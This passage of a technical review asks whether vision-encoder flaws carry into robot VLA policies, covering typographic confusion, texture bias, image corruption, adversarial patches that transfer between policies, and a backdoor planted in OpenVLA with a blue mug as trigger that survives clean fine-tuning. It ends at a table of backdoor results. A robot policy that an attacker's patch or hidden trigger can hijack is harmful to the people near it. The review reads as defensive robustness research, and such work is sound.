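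Small writing may be illegible in a robot's camera image. If a 224-pixel frame covers 60 centimeters of table, a standard sticky note 7.6 centimeters wide takes up about 28 pixels, or two of the encoder's squares. A five-letter word on the note gets fewer than six pixels per letter, which makes handwriting nearly unreadable. Westerhoff and colleagues found that accuracy recovered as the note took up less of the picture. Large print would still be legible, and so would a small note seen by the robot's wrist camera as the hand approaches.

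A VLA also lacks the stored map that made things worse for the HomeRobot agent. It processes a new camera image every few movements, so it could recover once the note leaves its view. But a note fixed to an object stays in view while the robot reaches for it.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies showed a misleading word to π0.5, OpenVLA or GR00T, and perhaps nobody has published such a test. It wouldn't be hard to run in a simulator. Digital lettering is a reasonable stand-in for handwriting, since the two had the same effect on a contrastive model in about 85% of scenes in the SCAM photographs.

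One way to test whether printed text misleads a robot is to put a mug and a can on a table, swap their positions at random, and tell the robot to pick up the mug. The can carries a note, and only the writing on the note changes between conditions.

| The note on the can | What a wrong pick would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| blank | the policy is disturbed by any unfamiliar object |
| "cloud" | writing of any kind disturbs it |
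| "mug" | the word makes the can look like the goal |
| "pick up the can" | the policy reads the note and obeys it |

The trials should report how much more often the gripper goes to the can when the note reads "mug" than when it reads "cloud". The overall success rate would be less useful, because a policy can fail for many reasons unrelated to reading. Distinguishing a 15% rate of wrong picks from a 5% rate with reasonable confidence takes about 140 trials per note, or 560 per policy. Repeating the trials with larger and smaller lettering would show whether the effect persists at the sizes a robot would normally encounter.

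The same frames can show whether the confusion begins in the encoder. Researchers could train a simple classifier to tell the can from the mug using single patch tokens from frames without notes, and then apply it to patches that show the can but not the note. If the word "mug" changes the classifier's answer and the robot reaches for the can, the confusion probably began in the encoder. If the classifier still identifies the can but the robot reaches for it anyway, the later layers are responding to the writing. Switching off the text-reading heads, as Liu and colleagues did, wouldn't separate these two cases, because it would remove the word's effect in both.

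RDT-1B would be the best policy to test first, because its frozen SigLIP is the 384-pixel version that matched the image to the written word instead of the object in about 15% of the SCAM scenes, and it has no VLM that might read the note and follow it as an instruction. Octo has no pretrained vision encoder and should be unable to read, so if it also reached for the can marked "mug" more often than the can marked "cloud", the experiment would be flawed.

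## Do texture confusions and missed visual details recur in robots?

Researchers have tested robot policies with new surfaces, lighting and camera positions far more often than with printed words, so there are many success rates to compare, but few of these tests isolate the vision encoder. A policy can fail in a repainted kitchen simply because all its demonstrations came from one kitchen. Whether CLIP and SigLIP have a texture bias also needs checking, because the bias was first found in older networks.

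### A cat with an elephant's skin

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's wrinkled skin. They used a style-transfer program, which keeps the outlines in one photograph and repaints them with the patterns from another. Their cue-conflict test has 1,280 pictures in 16 categories. Researchers usually drop the 80 pictures whose shape and texture belong to the same category.

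The shape bias of a model is the share of shape answers among all the answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

Suppose a model gives the shape's category for 480 of the 1,200 pictures, the texture's category for 320, and some other category for 400. Shape bias excludes those 400, so the model's score is 480/800, or 60%. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a shape bias of 96% for people, 22% for ResNet-50 (a convolutional network trained on ImageNet) and about 60% for CLIP's large vision transformer.

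CLIP therefore relies on texture much less than the network best known for texture bias. Training on captions may be part of the reason. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023), CLIP models of two architectures had 7% and 12% more shape bias than their conventionally trained counterparts. Model size doesn't explain CLIP's shape bias, because *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) found a shape bias of 0.54 in a large CLIP model and 0.63 in a smaller one trained on the same data. That study and *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) report that fine-tuning on ImageNet weakened this bias, so robot training might weaken it too.

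A model that recognizes almost nothing could also score 60% on this test, for example by naming the shape in 48 pictures and the texture in 32. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* and show that many of the pictures are hard to recognize. When convolutional networks could choose from all the ImageNet categories, they named the shape in only 4% of pictures and the texture in 21%. People also agreed far less about the textures than about the shapes.

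Kim and colleagues made a new test that shows shape and texture in separate images and measures how highly a model ranks the right category. ResNet-50's texture bias fell from 0.77 on the old test to 0.49 on the new one, which is almost exactly neutral. OpenCLIP and DINOv2 were both biased toward shape.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time from images. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the images into small squares and shuffled them. People kept 76% after the same shuffling. ResNet-50 thus seems to have depended mainly on small pieces of outline. Of the models tested, those trained with language came closest to people.

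The best evidence for SigLIP comes from *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on pairs of generated images made from the same 16 square patches. The patches form one animal or object in one arrangement and a different one in the other, such as a wolf and an elephant. Because the patches are the same, a model can't tell the two images apart by texture. It gets a point only if it recognizes both, and guessing among the nine categories would succeed about 1% of the time.

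| Model | Training | Both pictures recognized (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SigLIP, base size | images with captions | 77.8 |
| DINOv2, base size | images alone | 61.1 |
| Vision transformer, base size | labeled ImageNet photographs | 23.6 |

The last model is slightly more accurate than SigLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so general ability doesn't explain the gap. DINOv2, which was trained without captions, also did well, so a model can learn shape without them. SigLIP still uses texture, as people do, but these results don't support the idea that it recognizes objects mainly by texture.

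### What a VLM inherits from CLIP

Most of the VLMs that Gavrikov and colleagues tested had more shape bias than CLIP, with scores from 52.9% to 73.8% when they answered multiple-choice questions. The team also compared eleven VLMs with their own vision encoders and found that a VLM's shape bias differed from its encoder's by −9.5 to +7.4 points.

The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 and its CLIP encoder made many of the same errors. Their error consistency was 76.8%, where 0% is the overlap expected by chance and 100% is complete agreement. If each had named the shape in half of the pictures, they would have disagreed on about 12% of all the pictures.

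However, Gavrikov and colleagues moved one VLM's shape bias between 49% and 72% by rewording the prompt, with little effect on its accuracy. The encoder's output must therefore contain both shape and texture cues, and the language model determines which one is used. A robot policy could learn from its demonstrations to use either.

### Pictures that CLIP can hardly tell apart

Missing visual detail is a separate weakness. In 2024, Tong and colleagues looked for pairs of photographs that have almost the same embedding in CLIP but not in DINOv2. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. People easily see the differences, which include the direction an animal faces and the number and positions of objects.

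Their benchmark, MMVP, has 300 questions for VLMs about 150 such pairs. Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine types and found that VLMs built on CLIP often did badly on the same types as CLIP. The correlation was above 0.7 for LLaVA 1.5 and another VLM, InstructBLIP. But a correlation across nine types is weak evidence that CLIP causes the VLMs' failures. Counting, for example, might be hard for CLIP because captions rarely give numbers, and hard for a language model for a different reason.

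SigLIP has the same weakness to a lesser degree. In a version of the test for contrastive encoders, SigLIP So400m matched both pictures to their descriptions in about 38% of pairs, compared with about 19% for OpenAI's large CLIP. SigLIP did no better with 384-pixel images than with 224-pixel ones, so low resolution wasn't the main problem. The comparison somewhat favors SigLIP because the team picked the original pairs for confusing OpenAI's CLIP. For the same reason, MMVP can't fairly rank CLIP against DINOv2.

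A robot may need such details to grasp a mug by its handle. But Tong and colleagues chose the pairs by their pooled vectors. Most policies receive the patch tokens, which could still differ clearly within a pair.

In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024), El Banani and colleagues trained small decoders on these local features from frozen encoders to estimate how far away each surface is and which way it faces. DINOv2 did best, and CLIP did much worse. They also tested whether an encoder gives the same point on an object similar features from two viewpoints. All the encoders, including DINOv2, got worse at this as the viewpoints moved apart.

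### Repainted rooms and moved cameras

The largest set of robot results comes from a simulator. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) took policies trained on LIBERO's household tasks and tested them on versions of those tasks with one aspect changed at a time. According to *DIVA* (2026), the benchmark contains 10,030 task variants, including 1,076 with new backgrounds, 1,142 with new lighting, 1,601 with image noise and 1,599 with a different camera view.

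Fei and colleagues varied the backgrounds by repainting walls, tables and floors with textures from a set of 950. They changed the color and direction of the light, the shine on objects and the shadows. They moved the main camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene or tilted it by a few degrees. The table gives success rates in percent from their first round of tests.

| Policy | Source of visual features | Unchanged | New background | New lighting | Image noise | Moved camera |
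| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | SigLIP and DINOv2 | 76.5 | 25.3 | 4.4 | 19.3 | 1.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | SigLIP and DINOv2 | 97.1 | 92.4 | 85.8 | 76.7 | 59.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | SigLIP and DINOv2 | 95.3 | 92.5 | 68.2 | 51.4 | 16.8 |
| π0 | SigLIP | 94.2 | 78.5 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 15.8 |
| π0-FAST | SigLIP | 85.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 66.4 |
| NORA | Alibaba's encoder for Qwen2.5-VL | 87.9 | 50.5 | 31.0 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
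| WorldVLA | image autoencoder | 79.1 | 14.5 | 29.4 | 12.2 | 0.3 |

The background column is the closest to a test of texture, although the objects keep their usual surfaces. OpenVLA lost 51 points there. OpenVLA-OFT, which began from OpenVLA's weights, lost less than 5, and its version without a wrist camera lost less than 3. All three policies inherited the same encoders, so an inherited sensitivity to texture can't explain OpenVLA's loss by itself. OpenVLA-OFT also changed how the policy outputs actions and how its developers fine-tuned it, and either change could have reduced the loss.

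More recent policies also work well with new backgrounds, whether or not they use SigLIP. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a policy that succeeds 94.1% of the time with new backgrounds, and reports higher success rates for π0.5 (SigLIP) and X-VLA (DaViT).

How well a policy handles new lighting and noise depends heavily on its cameras. Removing the wrist camera lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 18 points under new lighting and 25 under noise. OpenVLA, NORA and WorldVLA have no wrist camera, and all three did badly under both conditions, although their encoders differ. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three policies with a wrist camera still succeeded 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of the time.

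The scores in the camera column are even harder to attribute to the encoder. π0 and π0-FAST both started from PaliGemma and its SigLIP encoder, but their scores differ by 51 points when the camera moves. OpenVLA, NORA and WorldVLA have no encoder in common, yet all three fail almost every time. Their scores are too close to zero to show finer differences between the encoders.

A policy can also fail when the camera moves, even if its encoder works perfectly. Many policies output movements in fixed room coordinates, so they have to learn how positions in the image correspond to positions in the room. Moving the camera changes that correspondence, so the arm would reach to the wrong place even if the encoder located the mug correctly in the new image. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) supports this explanation with a policy that expresses its movements relative to the current scene.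 It reached 69.7% with moved cameras, which the paper attributes to the way the policy represents actions rather than to better vision.

Narrow training data is another cause. After Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied scenes, its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Its success rate with new backgrounds was already high and rose only from 91.0% to 93.9%. The extra training may have changed the encoder too, so these results don't prove that the original encoder was adequate, but they do show that starting from SigLIP and DINOv2 didn't make the failure inevitable.

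π0.5 and π0 both start from SigLIP, but their reported scores differ widely. Over all seven kinds of change, π0 scored 53.6% in Fei and colleagues' benchmark, while *ΔWAM* implies 85.7% for π0.5 in October 2026. The figures come from different studies, and the training may have differed, but the 32-point gap is large enough that causes other than the original encoder could matter a lot.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, collected similar figures for RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. π0 fell from 46.4% in clean scenes to 16.3% in randomized ones, while π0.5 (43.0% to 43.8%) and X-VLA (72.9% to 72.8%) barely changed. Diffusion Policy, which has no large pretrained encoder, fell from 28.0% to 0.6%. Chen and colleagues see this collapse as an early sign that visual features drive robustness. But they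 copied the figures for other policies from several papers, and they trained their own policy on 25,000 demonstrations in randomized scenes. A policy trained in such scenes should do well in them with almost any reasonable encoder.

### Success without recognizing the object

LIBERO may not reveal when policies miss visual details, because its tasks can often be done without them. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the tasks that involve picking up different objects. When they told policies to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots often carried out the original task. Moving the target object to a new place hurt performance much more than adding other objects around it.

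A robot that has memorized where the soup can stands could succeed just as often even if its encoder confused the soup with the sauce in every frame. A high score on LIBERO-Plus is therefore weak evidence that an encoder captures details. A low score may result from the robot relying on a memorized position that is no longer correct.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their policy starts from a small DINOv2 encoder, which produces 256 patch tokens per camera. Compressing these to 48 before they reached the action head raised success on LIBERO from 83.2% to 97.0%. The 48 tokens can still hold a lot of information, because the policy learns what to put in them. But if LIBERO depended on small details across the image, such heavy compression would probably have done some harm.

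Researchers could better test for missed detail by adapting the idea behind MMVP. They could build pairs of scenes that CLIP or SigLIP scores as nearly identical but that require different movements, such as a mug with its handle on the left in one scene and on the right in the other. As with printed words, a classifier trained on the patch tokens could show whether the encoder or a later part of the policy loses the detail.

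### Corrupted images

Camera faults test vision more directly than moving the camera does, because a fault doesn't change the movement the robot should make. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 and SmolVLA on ten long LIBERO tasks.

| Image | π0.5 (%) | SmolVLA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
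| clean | 90 | 43 |
| random noise in every pixel | 87 | 13 |
| black square in the center | 65 | 16 |
| blurred water drops | 68 | 11 |
| black lines over 20% of the image | 62 | 1 |
| black lines over 50% of the image | 2 | 0 |

Both policies use encoders derived from SigLIP. Random noise lowered π0.5's success rate by only 3 points but cut SmolVLA's by more than two-thirds. If contrastive training made encoders fragile to noise in general, π0.5's success rate should have dropped sharply too. SmolVLA's encoder is smaller and stayed frozen during robot training, but the whole policy is also weaker without noise, so we can't tell which difference matters.

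The black lines stopped both policies almost completely. This may be related to how a vision transformer divides an image into squares, since lines scattered across the frame alter most of the squares, while a black block in the center leaves the outer ones untouched. The lines covered half the picture, but a separate network that filled in the missing parts restored π0.5's success to 87%, so the uncovered half still held useful information. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues had trained that network on frames from the same ten tasks, so it may have filled some gaps with details it memorized in training.

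A policy can appear to have a vision problem even when its images are clean. In *ActFovea*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) blended a fixed pattern into part of π0's camera images, and success on LIBERO fell from 93.0% to 49.3%. When they instead delivered intact images late, success fell from 92.6% to 76.2%. The encoder handled the late images normally, but the robot had moved since the camera took them.

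### Swapping only the encoder

To isolate the encoder's effect, researchers have to change the encoder and keep everything else the same. Sharma and colleagues did this on a real two-armed robot with dexterous hands. They froze each encoder, trained the same policy on top of it with up to 200 demonstrations per task, and ran 12 trials of each task. The last column is CAIP, their own encoder, trained on first-person human video. Scores are success rates in percent.

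| Task | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 | DINOv2 | CAIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fold shorts | 12.5 | 4.2 | 22.9 | 68.8 |
| pour | 70.8 | 35.4 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| pick fruit | 37.5 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 56.3 |
| dispense soap | 83.3 | 93.8 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| turn on a lamp | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| pull a tissue | 25.0 | 25.0 | 20.8 | 72.9 |
| average | 42.4 | 43.4 | 42.0 | 76.0 |

The average success rates for SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 are effectively tied, so DINOv2's advantage in estimating depth didn't make this robot more successful overall. On individual tasks, however, DINOv2 beat SigLIP 2 by 46 points at pouring and lost to it by 44 at dispensing soap. With only 12 trials per task, chance would often produce gaps of 10 or 15 points, but gaps of over 40 are probably real. The choice of encoder can therefore change which tasks a robot fails at without changing its overall success rate.

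Sharma and colleagues' scores for SigLIP and SigLIP 2 in this table differ by an average of 16 points per task, slightly more than the 12 points between SigLIP and DINOv2. Both differences could be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that the two SigLIP encoders share a pattern of failures.

CAIP is the strongest evidence that the encoder itself can limit a robot's performance. It started from SigLIP 2 Large, which is smaller than the So400m version it was compared with. With the same policy, demonstrations and robot, CAIP's average success rate was 33 points higher. SigLIP 2's features must have lacked something these tasks needed, or contained it in a form the policy couldn't easily learn to use.

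Sharma and colleagues also changed the lighting and added distracting objects in three of the tasks. They tested CAIP and two other encoders this way: the one from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and MVP, which learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images.

| Frozen encoder | Normal (%) | Extra lamp (%) | Dimmed (%) | Two distractors (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5's | 36.1 | 22.2 | 24.3 | 28.5 |
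| MVP | 52.1 | 5.6 | 17.4 | 9.7 |
| CAIP | 81.3 | 51.4 | 43.1 | 52.8 |

With an extra lamp, the policy using MVP lost almost nine-tenths of its successes, while the other two policies lost a little over a third. Only the encoder differed, so it must have caused the gap. MVP didn't learn from captions, so fragility under new lighting isn't limited to contrastive encoders. We would need to run the same test on SigLIP and DINOv2 to know how much they contribute to lighting failures.

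### Textures designed to cause failure

The most damaging textures are those an attacker computes. *Tex3D* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the pattern on an object's surface until the policy's actions go wrong, and keeps the pattern effective as the robot moves. In simulation, these textures raised the failure rates of four VLAs, including OpenVLA, on all four LIBERO task suites.

Such patterns reveal little about ordinary texture bias because the search for them can exploit any feature that affects the robot's movement. It could therefore also succeed against an encoder that recognizes objects mainly by shape. *Tex3D* uses control tests to separate the effects of the optimized patterns from those of ordinary color shifts and rendering faults, and concludes that the optimization causes most of the failures.

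*Eva-VLA* (2025) applies a similar search to conditions that can arise without an attacker. It adjusts object positions and lighting continuously to find the settings that disturb a policy most, and also searches for disruptive image regions. The resulting failure rates reflect the worst conditions found, so they can't be compared with the LIBERO-Plus scores, which average over many changes not chosen for their effect on a particular policy.

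## Does an attack made on one encoder work on other robots that share it?

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to disturb a model's output wherever it appears in view. An attacker computes it using one model, the source. If the patch also disturbs a second model, the target, the attack has transferred, which suggests that the two models respond to some of the same features. Researchers mostly study transfer as a security problem, but it can also indicate how much two policies have in common.

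Attack transfer is an imperfect measure of shared weaknesses. Any patch hides part of the scene, so researchers need a meaningless pattern of the same size as a control. Robots also rarely encounter computed patterns by accident, so two policies that fail on the same patch could still differ in which kitchens they fail in.

### Encoders and the VLMs built on them

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for one faint pattern that would disrupt any CLIP-style encoder when added to any image. They computed it against a pool of up to 64 encoders, then tested it on nine encoders outside the pool, including one SigLIP model. They scored the attack by the share of original accuracy each encoder lost, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%.

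The nine encoders lost an average of 75.6% of their accuracy over eight sets of photographs when the pattern was computed against the full pool. They lost 69.2% when it was computed against 16 encoders and 48.4% when it was computed against one. None of the nine was in the pool, so shared weights probably aren't the main reason the attack transfers. Architecture seems to be part of the reason, because patterns computed on convolutional encoders worked poorly against vision transformers. Training data may also contribute, since encoders trained on satellite and aerial images produced patterns that looked like such images.

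So transfer between two robots wouldn't prove that their encoders have a common ancestor. Similar training on captioned images might be enough.

The same pattern also lowered four VLMs' scores on a standard captioning test, by 64.1% for BLIP2, 53.3% for OpenFlamingo, 29.6% for LLaVA and 28.6% for MiniGPT-4.

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger effect with a change computed separately for each image. The attack uses only the vision encoder, without the language model, the question or the correct answer, and pushes the encoder's output for an image as far as possible from its normal output. Across three VLMs, it lowered the average caption score by 94.5% and accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 75.7%. Accuracy on general questions about images fell less, by 45.2%, perhaps because the VLMs can guess many answers from the question.

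Mei and colleagues also compared attacks on CLIP's class token with attacks on its patch tokens. With changes of equal strength, LLaVA's caption score fell from 115.5 to 25.5 when they attacked the class token and to 7.1 when they attacked the patch tokens. Researchers who test with an attack designed to fool CLIP as a classifier may therefore underestimate the danger to a policy that reads patch tokens.

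Their transfer tests are the most directly relevant to shared encoders. FARE, one of the encoders they tested, is a version of OpenAI's CLIP that other researchers trained further to resist attacks. The table gives caption scores.

| VLM | Vision encoder | No attack | Attack made on CLIP | Attack made on FARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA 1.5 | OpenAI's CLIP | 115.5 | 3.7 | 38.7 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | FARE | 102.4 | 100.4 | 48.6 |
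| MiniGPT-4 | a different encoder | 96.7 | 55.2 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-VL | a larger CLIP-style encoder | 138.5 | 131.2 | 101.4 |

CLIP and FARE have the same architecture and derive from the same model, but the attack made on CLIP lowered the score of LLaVA with FARE by only two points. It did far more damage to MiniGPT-4, whose encoder is less closely related, although Mei and colleagues allowed a stronger change to the image in that test. FARE's extra training was meant to defeat such attacks, so ordinary fine-tuning would probably reduce transfer less.

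Transfer also depends on direction. The attack made on FARE cut the score of the LLaVA with CLIP by two-thirds, while the attack made on CLIP hardly worked on the LLaVA with FARE. Mei and colleagues suggest that a resistant encoder forces the attack to make deeper changes, which then affect other encoders too. A failed transfer in one direction therefore doesn't show that two models have little in common.

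All these attacks change pixels across the whole digital image. Someone in the same room as a robot can't do that, but could put up a poster.

### Attacking a robot through its encoder alone

Adversarial patches can also make robots fail. The first ones for VLAs targeted OpenVLA's actions, and computing them required the whole policy's weights. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that can be computed from the encoders alone. It shifts the image tokens from their normal values and disrupts how they match the words of the instruction. They report that the patch made several VLAs fail much more often on LIBERO's tasks, and that OpenVLA was the most vulnerable.

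This result is evidence that encoder flaws can cause robot failures, because an error introduced at the encoder passed through the language model and action head and spoiled the task. "Model-agnostic" in the title means that the method works on policies of different designs, not that one printed patch defeats every robot. The attacker still needs the encoder weights of the policy under attack.

Those weights are sometimes easy to get, since RDT-1B's encoder is simply Google's published SigLIP.

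### From OpenVLA to its relatives and to π0

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most informative comparison for a shared encoder. They computed two patches using only OpenVLA and tested them on other policies in the LIBERO simulator. One patch came from a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned in the simulator, and the other came from the original version, which was trained on recordings of real robots. The table gives average success rates in percent over LIBERO's four task suites.

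| Policy tested | No patch | Patch from simulator version | Patch from real-robot version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned for LIBERO | 76.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.25 | 5.75 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a separate model for each suite | 97.0 | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| π0 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.5 |

The patch still worked on OpenVLA-OFT, whose action head differs from OpenVLA's, so what the two policies share must lie largely before the action head. Two other results support this. Earlier patches, computed from OpenVLA's actions, left the first OpenVLA-OFT model with success rates between 41% and 69%. When Lu and colleagues dropped the part of their method that disturbs the features leaving the encoder and projector, the success rate of the separately tuned models rose from 61.5% to 85.75%. Dropping the parts aimed at the language model's attention or at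 the meaning of the instruction changed the rate by at most two points.

A model's robot training seems to matter, as well as the model it was built from. When attacked with a patch made on a model trained on the long-task suite, the separately tuned models succeeded on only 3% of attempts in that suite, compared with 66%, 43% and 62% in the other three. Shared training doesn't fully explain the gap, because long tasks also offer more chances to go wrong. The long-task suite also had the lowest success rate with the real-robot patch, at 27%.

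π0 lost only 6 points to the first patch. Each of its scores comes from 400 attempts, which puts the margin of error on the difference at about 4 points either way. Six versions of the earlier patches left π0 at about 90% on average, so roughly 2 of the 6 points may be due to having any patch in view. OpenVLA itself lost about 5 points to a patch of random noise. The real-robot patch cost π0 8.5 points, but the two patches' scores are too close to say that it was the stronger one.

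The attack therefore didn't transfer between OpenVLA and π0, even though both use vision encoders that started from SigLIP. Later training could have changed those encoders in different ways.

I find another explanation just as plausible. Lu and colleagues computed their patches against OpenVLA's combined SigLIP and DINOv2 features. A patch that worked mainly by disturbing the DINOv2 features would do little to π0, which has no DINOv2, even if the two models' SigLIP encoders still responded almost identically. Computing a patch against OpenVLA's SigLIP features alone and testing it on π0 would help separate these explanations.

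π0's wrist camera and joint angles could also help it to ignore a patch in the main view, but OpenVLA-OFT normally receives both too.

These percentages depend on the size of the patch. Roughly tripling the patch's area reduced the success rate of the separately tuned models from 80% to 21%. A larger patch might also affect π0 more, so the comparison only holds for patches of one size.

Lu and colleagues also tested their patches on a real robot arm. It attempted three tasks three times each and failed every time. They don't name the policy that controlled the arm, so we can't tell from this test whether the attack transferred from one family of policies to another.

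### When must a shift in one model appear in another?

Lu and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect transfer. Let $f_s(x)$ be the source's features for image $x$, after the encoder and projector, and $f_t(x)$ the target's. They assume that a fixed matrix $A$ turns one into the other, apart from a residual $e(x)$:

$$f_t(x)=f_s(x)A+e(x)$$

Adding a patch shifts the source's features by $\Delta_s$, the target's by $\Delta_t$ and the residual by $\Delta_e$. Subtracting the equation for the clean image from the one for the patched image gives

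$$\Delta_t=\Delta_s A+\Delta_e$$

Two facts then lead to a lower limit. A matrix stretches any vector by at least its smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}(A)$. And if the residual shifts by at most $\varepsilon$, it can cancel at most that much of the result. Therefore

$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert\Delta_s\rVert-\varepsilon$$

Suppose the patch shifts the source's features by 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 1.5. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.2, the target must shift by at least 0.2 × 10 − 1.5 = 0.5. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.1, the lower bound is 0.1 × 10 − 1.5 = −0.5, which guarantees nothing because a distance can't be negative. The target may still shift a lot in the second case.

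Mei and colleagues prove a simpler version for the step from the vision encoder to the language model. If the projector is a single linear layer, as in PaliGemma, there is no residual, so a shift in the patch tokens must reach the language model unless $\sigma_{\min}$ is zero.

Between two policies, the bound is probably too weak to be useful, because $\sigma_{\min}$ describes the worst direction out of thousands. In an invented case with two features, suppose $A$ multiplies the first by 0.9 and the second by 0.01. The smallest singular value is then 0.01, so for a shift of 10 the bound is 0.01 × 10 − 1.5, which is negative and guarantees nothing. But if the patch shifts only the first feature, the target must shift by at least 0.9 × 10 − 1.5 = 7.5. An attack transfers when it shifts features along directions that both models use, even if the models have little else in common.

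Lu and colleagues checked their assumption by fitting a linear map from the source's features to the target's. The map accounted for about 65% of the variation in the target's features ($R^2 \approx 0.654$). They also found a small set of directions in which the two models' features were almost perfectly correlated. These results fit partial overlap better than they fit a useful value of $\sigma_{\min}$ across all directions.

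The paper doesn't say which two models the 0.654 describes. Its formula makes $A$ a square matrix, which requires both models' features to have the same length. That is true of OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT but not of OpenVLA and π0, whose projectors output vectors of 4,096 and 2,048 numbers. The figure therefore more likely describes OpenVLA and one of its close relatives, though the square matrix could be a simplification, since a linear fit doesn't need equal lengths. Because the pair is unconfirmed, 0.654 shouldn't be cited as a measure of how similar OpenVLA and π0 are.

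It also doesn't follow that shifting a target's features would make its task fail, because its action head could be insensitive to that particular shift.

### A patch that resembles a robot arm

A later attack, from *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), transfers much better. It is based on the idea that a policy has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. The patch weakens the features of the real arm and makes the policy respond as though the arm were where the patch is.

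The researchers computed the attack on a version of OpenVLA and tested it on two other policies, UniVLA and CronusVLA, each fine-tuned separately for the four LIBERO suites. The table gives average failure rates in percent, calculated from their results for each suite.

| Policy tested | No patch | Random noise | Best earlier patch | VLA-Hijack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniVLA | 5 | 7 | 23 | 74 |
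| CronusVLA | 8 | 10 | 13 | 21 |

The study's headline figure of 61.64% is an average over these eight models and three more versions of OpenVLA, which failed almost every time. Without those three, the average is about 47%.

The UniVLA results show that a weak patch can understate a weakness that two models share. The best earlier patch raised UniVLA's failures by only 18 points, while a better one raised them by 69. One patch computed on UniVLA also made the OpenVLA models fail 96% of the time. π0's loss of 6 to 9 points is therefore a lower bound on the weakness it shares with OpenVLA. A different attack might reveal more, but Fu and colleagues didn't test π0.

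It is less clear that this attack transferred between families of encoders. Fu and colleagues chose policies for their different ways of representing actions, and don't say which vision encoders those policies use. UniVLA appears to build on the same Prismatic VLM as OpenVLA. If so, it has the same pair of encoders, and strong transfer between such similar models is unsurprising. CronusVLA resisted the patch much better, possibly because it uses several frames at a time.

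Fine-tuning made a large difference even within UniVLA. The version tuned for object tasks failed in every attempt, while the version tuned for goal tasks failed in 25%. Each version made 500 attempts, so the gap is too large to be chance. So two robots with the same base policy could react quite differently to the same patch.

This kind of transfer may not need a shared encoder, because almost any policy trained on camera images of a robot will learn to recognize the arm, whatever encoder it started from. Fu and colleagues also tried an ordinary picture of an arm in place of the computed patch. The picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 16% to 66%, but UniVLA's average only from 5% to 10%. A second robot working in view of the first might cause the same confusion, so this is one of the few results here with an obvious counterpart in normal use.

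A cleaner test would compute a patch using only Google's published SigLIP, then try it on each robot policy. RDT-1B's performance should drop most because it uses a frozen copy of that encoder. OpenVLA and π0 should be affected less, in proportion to how much training has changed their encoders. Octo has no pretrained encoder, so the patch should lower its performance no more than random noise does. If Octo's performance dropped more than that, the patch would be exploiting something that robot policies learn from robot data.

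### Defects planted before a model is shared

A backdoor is a weakness that someone adds to a model on purpose, whereas a patch exploits one that already exists. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in view. If a popular base policy contained a backdoor, every robot whose policy was built from it might inherit the backdoor, unless fine-tuning removed it.

In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a base version of OpenVLA, with an everyday object such as a blue mug as the trigger. They then fine-tuned the model on clean data, separately for each of the four LIBERO suites, as an unsuspecting user would.

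| Fine-tuned for | Success without trigger (%) | Success with trigger (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| spatial tasks | 95.6 | 2.0 |
| object tasks | 98.0 | 0.0 |
| goal tasks | 94.0 | 5.0 |
| long tasks | 92.2 | 5.4 |

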